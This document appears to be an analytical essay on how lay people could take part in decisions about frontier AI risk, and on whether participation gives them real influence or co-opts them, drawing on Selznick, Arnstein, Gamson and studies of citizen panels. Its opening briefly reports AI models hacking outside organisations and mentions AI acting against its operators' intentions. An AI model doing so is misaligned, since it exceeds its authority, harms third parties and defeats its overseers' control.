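# Public participation in decisions about frontier AI risk: influence and co-optation of lay groups

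## Who decides how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, and where could lay people take part?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude. These models write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They could also cause severe harm by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting against the intentions of the people who run them. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked the company Hugging Face, and nine days later Anthropic said that its own models had hacked three organisations. *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (KTVU, 2026) lists similar incidents at Google and Meta.

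Governments and companies have long had to decide how much risk to accept from technologies such as nuclear reactors, waste stores and engineered crops, and they now face the same question over frontier AI. For more than fifty years they have invited lay people, meaning members of the public with no professional role in the technology or its regulation, to take part in such decisions. Critics have long suspected that this draws opponents into the process without changing the decision, which they call co-optation. To test that suspicion on frontier AI, it helps to know first which decisions exist and who makes them.

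### Setting a risk threshold

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk or capability beyond which a developer may not build or release a system without further safeguards. Most thresholds now in use come from AI companies' own safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards or a halt.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The policy contains four capability thresholds. One covers AI that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation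 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. The first five trustees had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees therefore represent the public in a sense, but the public did not choose them and no lay person has a seat.

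The February rewrite also weakened the effect of the thresholds. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now lists the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It adds that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

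In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds in the narrow sense, which state an amount of risk. A risk threshold might say, for instance, that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given sum of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure. Linking a capability to a risk takes expertise, but choosing the number of percentage points is largely a judgement about what people should have to put up with. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make that judgement.

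Companies have made one international promise about acceptable risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's copy, the companies are to define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate. The text does not define trusted actors, but the companies also promise to give them details that cannot be shared publicly, which suggests a group distinct from the public. Members of the public appear only in the eighth and last commitment, to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework, which a company that involves no lay people can meet by saying so.

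At the same summit, 27 governments also agreed to develop shared thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

In older industries, public authorities commonly set the acceptable level of risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents for someone living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk Americans generally face from other accidents.

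Experts who discussed such figures at the AI Action Summit in Paris were wary of copying them because frontier models keep changing, records of past incidents are thin, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it. According to the OECD's summary of the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants accepted that thresholds are full of value judgements and wanted the public to help set them.

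The contrast with aviation is easy to overstate, because officials at the aviation authority are no more lay people than Anthropic executives are. But the officials work for a body that answers to elected politicians, and US agencies normally have to publish draft rules and take comments from anyone.

### Continuing a training run

Outsiders see less of a model's training than of any other stage. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. Its own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development plans that follow, and afterwards inform the board and the Trust. The report needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies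 heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk.

In a recent example of this arrangement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. He could delay again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), which leaves the company to judge its own progress.

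Anthropic's pause was cautious and expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had joined the stock market eleven days earlier and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Leaving such decisions to companies is a problem because the developer loses money by waiting, while people who have never heard of the training run bear part of the risk of going ahead and have no formal role in the decision.

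### Releasing a model

Companies also make this decision, though governments have begun to gain some influence over it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began the rollout but reserved the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI defined Critical, applied the definition and decided which safeguards were sufficient. Later that month it halted the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

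Employees have some informal influence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on the worry inside the two companies. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* (2026) describes the arguments that followed. Some researchers would restrict access to the strongest systems, and others question whether to train stronger ones at all before safety methods improve. These arguments take place among staff, though they concern everybody's exposure to risk.

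The European Union has the strongest public powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places on providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum for industry, academia and civil society. An association might speak for lay people in the forum, but the Act reserves no places for lay people themselves.

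In June 2026, the US president ordered a voluntary scheme under which companies can let the government examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Choosing outside evaluators

Lay people who cannot inspect a model themselves depend on those who can, so it matters who picks the inspectors. Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the selection. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, an incentive to be candid and no financial interest in the company. They may publish their disagreements as long as they leave out confidential details. These rules are sensible, but they exclude lay people by design. Anthropic must obtain a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated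 AI research and the company has cut significant information from the public report. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), calls the capability condition a very high bar.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 follows the same pattern. Under it, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members to read the audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

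On 3 December, the companies, which still hire their own auditors, agreed to do so by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that food and drug regulation long ago stopped letting manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

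### Writing the law

Voting is the oldest formal role lay people have in decisions about frontier AI risk, but it is an indirect one, since the wording of a testing rule seldom decides an election. Companies are much more directly involved in drafting legislation. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on model testing in June 2026, and a draft bill it had shared with Congress later leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden.

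Amodei's November essay goes further than the accord. He wants regulators to have the power to block commercial releases and internal training where they find the risk unacceptable. If Congress agreed, the decisions in this section would pass from companies to public bodies, but that change alone would not let lay people make them.

Lay people could take part through the "Super Intelligence Force", which the US president created in October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring cite reports that the force will work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies, on a report due within 120 days. It is unclear how the force will gather their views or whether it must respond to them.

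### What forms could participation take?

*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) classifies procedures by whether information flows from the organiser to the public (communication), from the public to the organiser (consultation), or in both directions (participation proper). This is more useful for judging how well people understood one another than how much power they had. A two-way dialogue can leave a decision unchanged, while a referendum may settle it with a yes or no vote. *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions* (Beierle, 1998) distinguishes traditional procedures, such as hearings and advisory committees, from newer ones, such as citizens' juries, but newer procedures do not necessarily give participants more power. The table therefore sorts the main forms by who takes part and what they can make happen.

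| Form | Who takes part | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Anyone who sends in comments, often organised interests | None directly; in some procedures officials must reply to the main points |
| Hearing | Anyone who attends, or parties whom the authority admits | A statement on the record; admitted parties can sometimes present evidence and appeal |
| Advisory board | Members whom the organiser appoints, usually to cover a range of interests | Recommendations |
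| Convened panel (citizens' assembly, citizens' jury, deliberative poll) | Lay people whom the organiser selects for one process, often by lot | Recommendations or a record of opinion, unless the decision-maker has promised to follow them |
| Local partnership | Residents and local authorities, working with the developer over years | Negotiated conditions, sometimes a budget, sometimes a veto (a right to stop the project) |
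| Referendum | All eligible voters | The decision itself where the law makes the vote binding; otherwise advice |

All six channels are formal participation because the decision-maker or the law sets up the procedure. Lay people also form their own citizen groups, which have their own members and aims and may use these channels or fight a project from outside them.

Some forms of participation suit decisions about frontier AI better than others. A company or regulator can publish a draft threshold months ahead, so a consultation or a convened panel could consider it. A training run is secret and commercially sensitive, and the public tends to learn of a delay afterwards, so lay people could influence such decisions only through a standing body with access to confidential material. The local partnership has no obvious counterpart, because it relies on a project with neighbours. A data centre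 has neighbours, but the risk from the model inside extends beyond the local area.

### Why involve lay people at all?

In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about risk. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to take part in decisions that put them at risk. The substantive reason is that lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts', and they notice problems that experts miss. The instrumental reason is that participation makes a decision more legitimate, so people accept it more readily.

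Each argument plausibly applies to frontier AI. Newman and colleagues make the normative case, objecting that a few private companies decide what is safe enough while the risks fall on everyone. The substantive case is less settled. Few lay people can tell whether a test for weapons knowledge is any good. But experts themselves warned of groupthink at the Paris meeting, since the frameworks concentrate on much the same short list of dangers, and people with other experience might rank those dangers differently.

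The instrumental reason invites suspicion because it serves the organiser whether or not the participants change anything. Public acceptance can be valuable, since it may prevent years of litigation over a decision that deserved support. But acceptance is just as useful to a ministry or company that has already decided as to one that is still listening, and both will describe the exercise the same way. Anthropic, for example, wants the judgements of its outside reviewers to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public". These reviewers cannot stop a model, but they are experts and can publish their objections, which gives the public some grounds for trust. If Anthropic put a panel of lay people in the same position, the public might feel just as reassured, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still make the decision.

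## How can real influence be told apart from co-optation?

Sociologists took the idea of co-optation largely from Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The US Congress created this federal agency in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the South. Its leaders often said that they worked with local people instead of ruling them from Washington, and Selznick examined how this affected the agency.

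Selznick defined co-optation as "the process of absorbing new elements into the leadership" or policy-making of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). This definition does not require bad faith, and it leaves open who ends up with power.

Selznick separated formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders visible positions, usually because people doubt its right to govern them or because it needs a dependable way to reach them. The outsiders share the work and the public responsibility, but the organisation keeps control of the decisions. In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power with people who are already strong enough to harm it. It tends to keep this quiet, since admitting it openly would weaken its authority with everyone else.

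### What the TVA gave away

The TVA did both. County farmers' associations helped run the programme that put TVA fertiliser on demonstration farms. This was formal co-optation, because the farmers handled the fertiliser while agents of the state agricultural colleges largely steered the associations. But the TVA left most of its farm programme to the colleges themselves, because it needed their goodwill and that of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers were prominent. The colleges' allies inside the agency then worked against some of its early policies. The TVA at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, but it ended up buying as little as it could. The same allies also tried to keep other federal farm programmes out of the valley, including one for poor farmers and tenants.

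So the TVA gained local acceptance by giving up part of its own policy. Researchers disagree about how much of the agency's history this explains. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, instead emphasises political conflicts within the New Deal, policy networks and plain domination. Selznick's broader point has some statistical support, though. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an analysis of 500 organisations over five years, found that outside partners can lead an organisation to favour its more advantaged clients.

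Outsiders can change an organisation that absorbs them, but those who changed the TVA already had power of their own. Members of the public who join an advisory body usually don't, which makes them more like the farmers in the county associations than the colleges. Visible seats are also poor evidence of influence, because the real bargaining may happen elsewhere.

Critics of participation tend to use "co-optation" more narrowly than Selznick did, only for cases in which the people who already controlled the decision keep control of it. This sense is more useful for judging a citizens' panel or a protest group's seat on a committee. The agricultural colleges Selznick studied were not co-opted in this sense, because they gained real influence over decisions.

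### How much power does the procedure give?

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. Her 1969 paper, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranks procedures on eight rungs by how much power they transfer to citizens.

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation are manipulation, in which officials put people on powerless committees to get their endorsement, and therapy, in which officials treat people's grievances as a fault in the people themselves. Arnstein counted neither as participation. She called the next three rungs tokenism. In informing, officials tell people what will happen; in consultation, they ask for people's views; and in placation, they let a few people give advice but keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, the sixth rung, where citizens can negotiate and make trade-offs.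 On the top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control, citizens hold most of the seats or manage the programme themselves.

Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim to have considered all sides when only some benefit. She illustrated this with a French student poster from the 1968 protests that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "They profit." By her standard, a company that seeks advice on its safety framework but keeps the final decision has reached placation at best.

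The ladder is a good guide to who may decide but a poor guide to what people need. Someone who lives beside a chemical depot may want a working alarm and honest medical data far more than a place on the management board. Serving on the board takes evenings and technical knowledge, and it makes members answerable for accidents they may have had little chance to prevent. According to the American Planning Association's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein set out several of the critics' objections to citizen control and still argued for pursuing it.

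A rung also describes a procedure, which does not determine the result. Residents with a majority on a board might approve a developer's plan unchanged, while angry letters in an ordinary consultation might stop one. I think this objection has limits, however.

Officials who want to keep a decision to themselves find it convenient to believe that nobody else wants to make it. They can only find out whether that is true by offering other people the chance.

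### What did the participants get?

William Gamson, another American sociologist, classified protest groups by their results. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups from the years 1800 to 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained the new advantages the group had set out to win. The two answers together give four possible outcomes.

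| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

A group that forms to stop a waste dump could meet any of four outcomes. If the authority negotiates with the group and moves the dump, the outcome is a full response. If it moves the dump but refuses ever to meet the group, the outcome is pre-emption. If it gives the group two seats on a monitoring committee and opens the dump on schedule, the outcome is co-optation. If the group gets neither the seats nor the move, the outcome is collapse. Most of Gamson's groups won both acceptance and advantages or neither, but some won only one. Pre-emption is especially relevant to a group deciding whether to join an official process or stay outside.

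The table is easiest to apply when a movement has one clear aim. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* lists the abolition of slavery and votes for women among the victories of social movements, and the failure to prevent the invasion of Iraq among their defeats. Few people would dispute those entries. But groups within one movement often want different things, and aims shift. Suppose the opponents of a reactor spend three years on an official committee, come to ask for better filters instead of cancellation, and get the filters. They have won what they last asked for but not what they first wanted. Sitting on the committee may have changed their demand, so it is fairer to judge the result against what they wanted when they joined. Even that can mislead, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

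### Citizen groups and convened panels fail in different ways

A citizen group has members, a reputation and usually a history of opposition, and it can lose all of them. It may come to depend on a grant from the authority it criticises, or accept confidential information that it cannot use in public. Its leaders may spend so much time with officials that they start explaining the officials' difficulties to their own members, who then leave or replace them. The authority is left with a cooperative partner who no longer represents anyone, and the opposition has lost its organisation.

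A convened panel disbands after its work is done, and it has no members or funds to lose and no campaign to abandon. But it can lend legitimacy to a decision that officials have already made, because it looks like a small version of the public.

A Belgian panel shows how hard it can be to tell whether participants had real influence. In autumn 2017 the Brussels regional parliament brought together 40 residents, selected at random within social categories, for four days of discussion about transport. Their recommendations went into the drafting of Good Move, a ten-year mobility plan. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, compared the recommendations with the plan and interviewed seven people closely involved.

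The officials writing the plan had taken a clear position against cars when the press was attacking their department. One of them called the panel's resolution "a godsend" and said the team could not have written it better. The minister's staff then used the resolution to tell hesitant parties that they had misjudged the public.

This could easily look like co-optation, because the department had already settled the plan's headings and presented its main ideas to the panel, whose support made those ideas easier to pass. But the parliament had organised the panel largely without the people drafting the plan, and they had little control over what the panel would recommend. Vrydagh thinks officials probably would not have dared to propose so ambitious a reform if the panel had defended the status quo. If he is right, the residents had real influence even though they mostly said what officials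 wanted to hear.

Asking what officials would have done if a panel had refused its endorsement can help show whether the panel had real influence. If they would have ignored the refusal and carried on, the panel gave them legitimacy and got nothing in return.

The Brussels officials also overstated the panel's result when they spoke of a "silent majority" behind the reform. Even a perfect random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, and these 40 had heard four days of expert evidence that their neighbours had not. Residents who disliked the plan had to argue against a body that appeared to speak for them.

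### Four tests

Arnstein's rungs describe power and Gamson's questions describe results, and a case of participation needs checking for both. Four questions do this:

1. Did the decision change?
2. Could participants say no to the project itself?
3. Did the decision-maker have to answer or comply?
4. Could participants still oppose afterwards?

A process can be worthwhile without passing all four tests, since advisers without a veto sometimes persuade people. The warning sign of co-optation is that opposition weakens while the decision stays the same, especially where the participants never had the means to refuse.

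Participants' power to refuse a project depends on more than whether they have a legal veto. A veto may be useless if it comes after the money has been spent or depends on information that only the developer has, and people without one may still block a project through the courts or by refusing to sell their land. Organisers can also keep refusal off the agenda through the question they set. The Brussels panel had to say what kind of neighbourhood its members wanted by 2030 and how they wanted to get around. That did little harm, since a city must manage its traffic somehow. The wording matters much more when doing nothing is a real option. If an AI company asks a panel which safeguards its next model needs, the panel has no obvious occasion to say that the company should not train the model.

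A duty to comply is easy to check if the recommendation is specific, but nearly impossible to check if it is vague. A duty to answer is weaker, because officials can give reasons that are not their real ones. The Brussels panel wanted a road toll only for drivers from outside the region, but officials instead put the idea of a charge per kilometre for everyone into the plan. They told Vrydagh that exempting residents would break European law, and that residents made many of the short car journeys the panel wanted to reduce. These are decent reasons, and Vrydagh takes them seriously, but he says that ruling out a pretext would take further research. He had reason to be cautious, because a member of the minister's cabinet told him that opponents of a measure often look for legal and technical arguments until "it becomes a huge mountain to climb".

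Researchers can partly judge whether a group is still free to oppose a project by checking whether it signed away its right to sue or promised not to criticise the project. Silence is harder to interpret, because a group may stop protesting when it gets what it wanted, when its members are tired, or when its leaders have grown comfortable. With a panel, the effect to look for is often on people who did not take part. Officials may tell them that the public has already been heard, and their objections may count for less than before.

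### Would the decision have been different without them?

Whether the decision changed is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because it requires a comparison with what would have been decided without the participants. Researchers often settle for looking for the participants' recommendations in the final policy and counting the matches as influence. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, found this to be one of three approaches in the literature on panels. In the other two, researchers look at whether policymakers considered the recommendations and at whether the panel changed institutions.

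A match between a group's recommendation and the final policy doesn't prove that the group had influence. Officials may have adopted the proposal because a lobby wanted it too, or because they had always meant to. Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts therefore proposed in 2020 that researchers also look at what decision-makers wanted beforehand. They distinguish five kinds of influence: a recommendation can repeat the existing agenda, add something small to it, introduce a new idea, change the policy's direction, or lead officials to abandon a plan.

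A panel can seem more influential than it was if the company had already planned some of what the panel recommended. In an invented case, an AI company convenes a panel on the conditions for releasing a frontier model. The panel makes 20 recommendations, the company adopts 12, and it announces in a press release that it has followed 60% of the public's advice. But a draft of the policy from the month before the panel first met already contained 9 of those 12 measures. So at most 3 of the recommendations, or 15%, changed the content of the policy, and the company's engineers, its insurer or a regulator might have suggested the same 3 measures while the panel was meeting.

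The real figures from Brussels followed much the same pattern. Vrydagh compared the panel's 74 ideas with the first version of the plan.

| Relation to the earlier agenda | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on it | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| On it, with a small addition | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The panel succeeded with 48 of its 74 ideas (65%) if any match counts, and with 32 (43%) if only full adoption counts. Officials fully adopted 25 of the 44 ideas that fitted their agenda but only 7 of the 30 new ones, which looks much like picking the convenient ones. Those 7 make up under a tenth of all the panel's ideas. None of the 74 conflicted outright with the agenda, so the panel did not test whether officials would reverse course.

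The count of 7 is probably too high as well. The officials drafting the plan had published no agenda of their own, so Vrydagh used the governing parties' 2014 agreement and the election programme of the minister's party as the earlier agenda. Those documents could have left out ideas the officials already had. When he interviewed the officials, they could not remember learning a single new idea from the panel. Pride may have influenced their answers, but the claim is plausible because they were transport specialists and the residents had had only four days.

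The same gap would be wider at an AI company, which need not publish a manifesto and has commercial reasons to keep its drafts private. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its panel had influence could give its draft decision to an independent body before the panel first met. Without a record like this, nobody outside the company can tell which measures came from the panel and which the company had already planned.

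### What the count leaves out

Participants may have had influence even if the count is low, because officials sometimes drop a plan when they expect resistance. Suppose the invented company had intended to release its model without limits on biology questions, but gave up the idea when it realised that a panel would discuss it in public. The panel would never see the plan or make a recommendation about it, so the panel's largest effect would not be counted. Similarly, a well-organised citizen group may keep its town off a list of possible sites without attending a meeting.

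Lay groups have real influence when officials drop a plan for fear of opposition, but this influence is very easy to claim because any campaigner can point to something that did not happen. A believable claim needs a draft, minutes or a witness to show that the plan existed and that officials dropped it for that reason. Such evidence tends to surface years later, if at all.

Participants can also save a plan that officials already favoured. In the invented case, the 9 measures from the earlier draft are not counted as the panel's influence, yet a finance director might have cut half of them if the panel had not publicly backed them. Something similar seems to have happened in Brussels, where the panel's support helped the minister win over reluctant parties. A cabinet member said a wider shift in public opinion on transport also helped.

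Vrydagh (2023), in *Unravelling a Mystery*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, concludes that a panel can expect to bring about large changes only when its advice fits what decision-makers already want. He is wary of giving a panel sole credit even for famous successes such as same-sex marriage in Ireland, where politicians and campaigners had already been working towards the reform. Panels are therefore a weak check on a decision-maker who is set on going ahead, though a well-timed push from one can still decide whether a reform passes.

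Counting recommendations also gives each one the same weight. One of the 3 new measures might be a clearer warning label or a rule that halts release after a failed safety test, and the percentage would be the same either way. Large comparative studies of participation have the same problem, because comparing many cases requires reducing each one to a score.

Some effects appear only after the decision. Two years after the Brussels panel, the regional parliament changed its rules to create permanent committees in which randomly selected residents sit with elected members. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) examines whether climate panels in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden became part of how those countries govern, as well as how the panels affected policy. Permanent committees are a real gain if they can affect what parliament does, but otherwise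 they give officials a standing source of endorsements. The same four questions therefore apply to every later committee.

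## How often does participation change a decision?

Vrydagh needed a line-by-line comparison and seven interviews to estimate what one Brussels panel had changed. Researchers who compare hundreds of cases cannot examine each one so closely. They reduce each case to a few scores, usually based on someone else's account, and they disagree about what to score. Some ask whether participants learned something or came to trust the authority, and others ask whether the environment ended up better protected. Only a few ask whether the authority did what participants had proposed, and even then, it might have done the same without them.

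### What 239 American cases count as success

Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, screened more than 1,800 case studies of public involvement in US environmental decisions since 1970 and kept 239. The cases range from public meetings about flood control to formal negotiations over hazardous waste. Three researchers coded more than 100 features of each case, mostly as low, medium or high, and discarded any score that was little better than a guess.

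The study counts five things as success, all of them measured among the people who took part.

| Goal | Cases with usable evidence | Share scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 117 | 77% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 172 | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 165 | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 195 | 58% |
| Building trust in the agency | 86 | 45% |

These are good results, and Beierle and Cayford conclude in *Democracy in Practice* (2002), their book on the same cases, that participation has improved environmental policy. But an agency could teach participants a great deal about groundwater, do exactly what it had already planned, and still score high on education and perhaps on trust. The score for public values comes closest to measuring a changed decision, but the 2001 paper does not compare the decisions with what the agencies would have done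 without participation.

A case can also score highly even though people who didn't take part dispute the decision. Near Rochester, New York, a state-selected task force of 11 people agreed on a plan to control the deer population, and the state adopted it. Protesters came to the press conference, and opponents then delayed the plan in court. Later, somebody planted fake pipe bombs at the homes of two households that supported it. Leaving out certain people or issues made agreement possible or easier in 36% of the 73 negotiated cases that resolved a conflict.

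The sample included only cases with an identifiable government agency, a distinct procedure and a published account with enough detail about the results. It therefore left out hearings that nobody wrote up and processes that fell apart before anyone took notes. Beierle and Cayford checked for this and found some bias towards successful cases, though not enough to change their main conclusions. That is reassuring about their comparisons between types of procedure, but much less so about the 58%, which shouldn't be read as the share of all American participation that works.

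### Better decisions and changed decisions

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the wider literature in 2008. A news summary reported its favourable verdict under the headline *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008). The council also advised agencies to explain from the start how they would use the public's input.

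The evidence behind the verdict was mostly indirect. According to *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, only a few studies had used control groups and random assignment, and even fewer of those dealt with environmental decisions. Researchers more often compared decisions that happened to involve different amounts of participation. But an agency that is willing to listen may both hold more meetings and change more of its plans, so researchers may mistake the effect of its willingness for an effect of the meetings.

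In *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2023) coded 305 published cases from 22 Western democracies. They measured success by the strength of the environmental provisions in the resulting plan, agreement or permit. Giving participants a share of the power to decide predicted strong provisions more consistently than any other feature they compared. However, agencies that share power may be the ones that already wanted strong protection.

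This is a poor measure of influence, however. Suppose the people living near a planned quarry care more about jobs than about the stream, and they talk the authority into a looser permit. The result counts as weak even though they changed the decision. Strict limits would count as a strong result even if the authority had always intended to set them and the campaigners who sought them had no effect. Challies, Newig and colleagues, working with a nearly identical collection of 307 cases, remarked that the literature had paid little attention to whether the results of participation inform policy decisions and get implemented.

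### The fate of 571 Spanish proposals

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed individual proposals from 39 participatory processes that local authorities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. The processes included strategic plans, advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the town's money. The researchers drew the processes at random within categories such as region and size of town, so well-known processes were no more likely to be chosen.

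The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process and looked for evidence of what had happened to them three to seven years later. They used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. If a council had welcomed a proposal but never acted on it, they counted it as not implemented. They dropped 40 proposals on which key informants contradicted each other.

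Councils had fully implemented 35% of the remaining 571 proposals, implemented roughly 31% in part or in altered form, and left about as many unimplemented. The middle category is generous, since it includes a facility that the council built in quite a different part of town and programmes that it started and then abandoned. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the common suspicion that councils ignore what people tell them.

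They fit better with the subtler suspicion that councils choose the proposals that suit them. Font and colleagues estimated how the chance of full implementation varied with the proposal and the process.

| Feature | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Fits existing policy and practice | 42% |
| Breaks with existing policy or practice | 26% |
| Governing party and responsible officials both fully support it | 46% |
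| At least one of them does not | 17% |
| Comes from a participatory budget | 51% |
| Comes from another kind of process | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones. Well-run processes, with facilitators, outside experts and good information, did better than poorly run ones. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no measurable difference.

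Font and colleagues think that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation. If so, 35% overestimates participation's influence, perhaps by a lot. They also warn that the sample omits the worst processes, which leave no records, and that town hall staff, an important source, were reporting on their own employers' conduct.

The figures on internal support deserve particular caution. Politicians and officials both fully agreed with 78% of the proposals, which is surprisingly high for local government, and the researchers say the measure may overstate agreement. Someone who spent two years building a footpath, for example, may remember supporting it from the start, which would make support look like a better predictor than it was.

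### What the OECD knows about convened panels

The most favourable figures come from a 2020 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The report covered 289 panels of randomly selected people. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that, among the cases with data on implementation, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76%, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%.

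But the 76% comes from only the 55 cases with such data, so it amounts to about 42 panels out of 289. If none of the other panels got most of their recommendations carried out, the true share would be about 15%, and if all of them did, it would be about 95%. The missing cases probably did worse, because authorities have more reason to report on panels whose advice they followed.

It is also somewhat unclear what total the percentages are based on. The chapter describes the data as covering "the implementation of commitments made" in response to recommendations, but then gives shares of the recommendations themselves. An authority that commits to 5 of 20 recommendations and carries out all 5 has a rate of 100% on the first reading and 25% on the second. Only 7% of the panels had an independent evaluation and 17% an academic analysis, while the usual method of evaluation was an anonymous survey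 of the participants. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė themselves call the impact data limited and say a robust conclusion would need more.

Česnulaitytė says in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* that the collection does not represent all the cases in each country either. About half of the panels were local, only 15% were national, and urban planning was the most common subject.

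The number of panels has grown, but data on implementation have not yet improved. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 panels in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 members, but gives no implementation rate. A later report, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, describes the impact of participation on policy as "often limited or difficult to assess", which is noticeably less favourable than the 76% figure would suggest.

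### Two counts of the French climate convention

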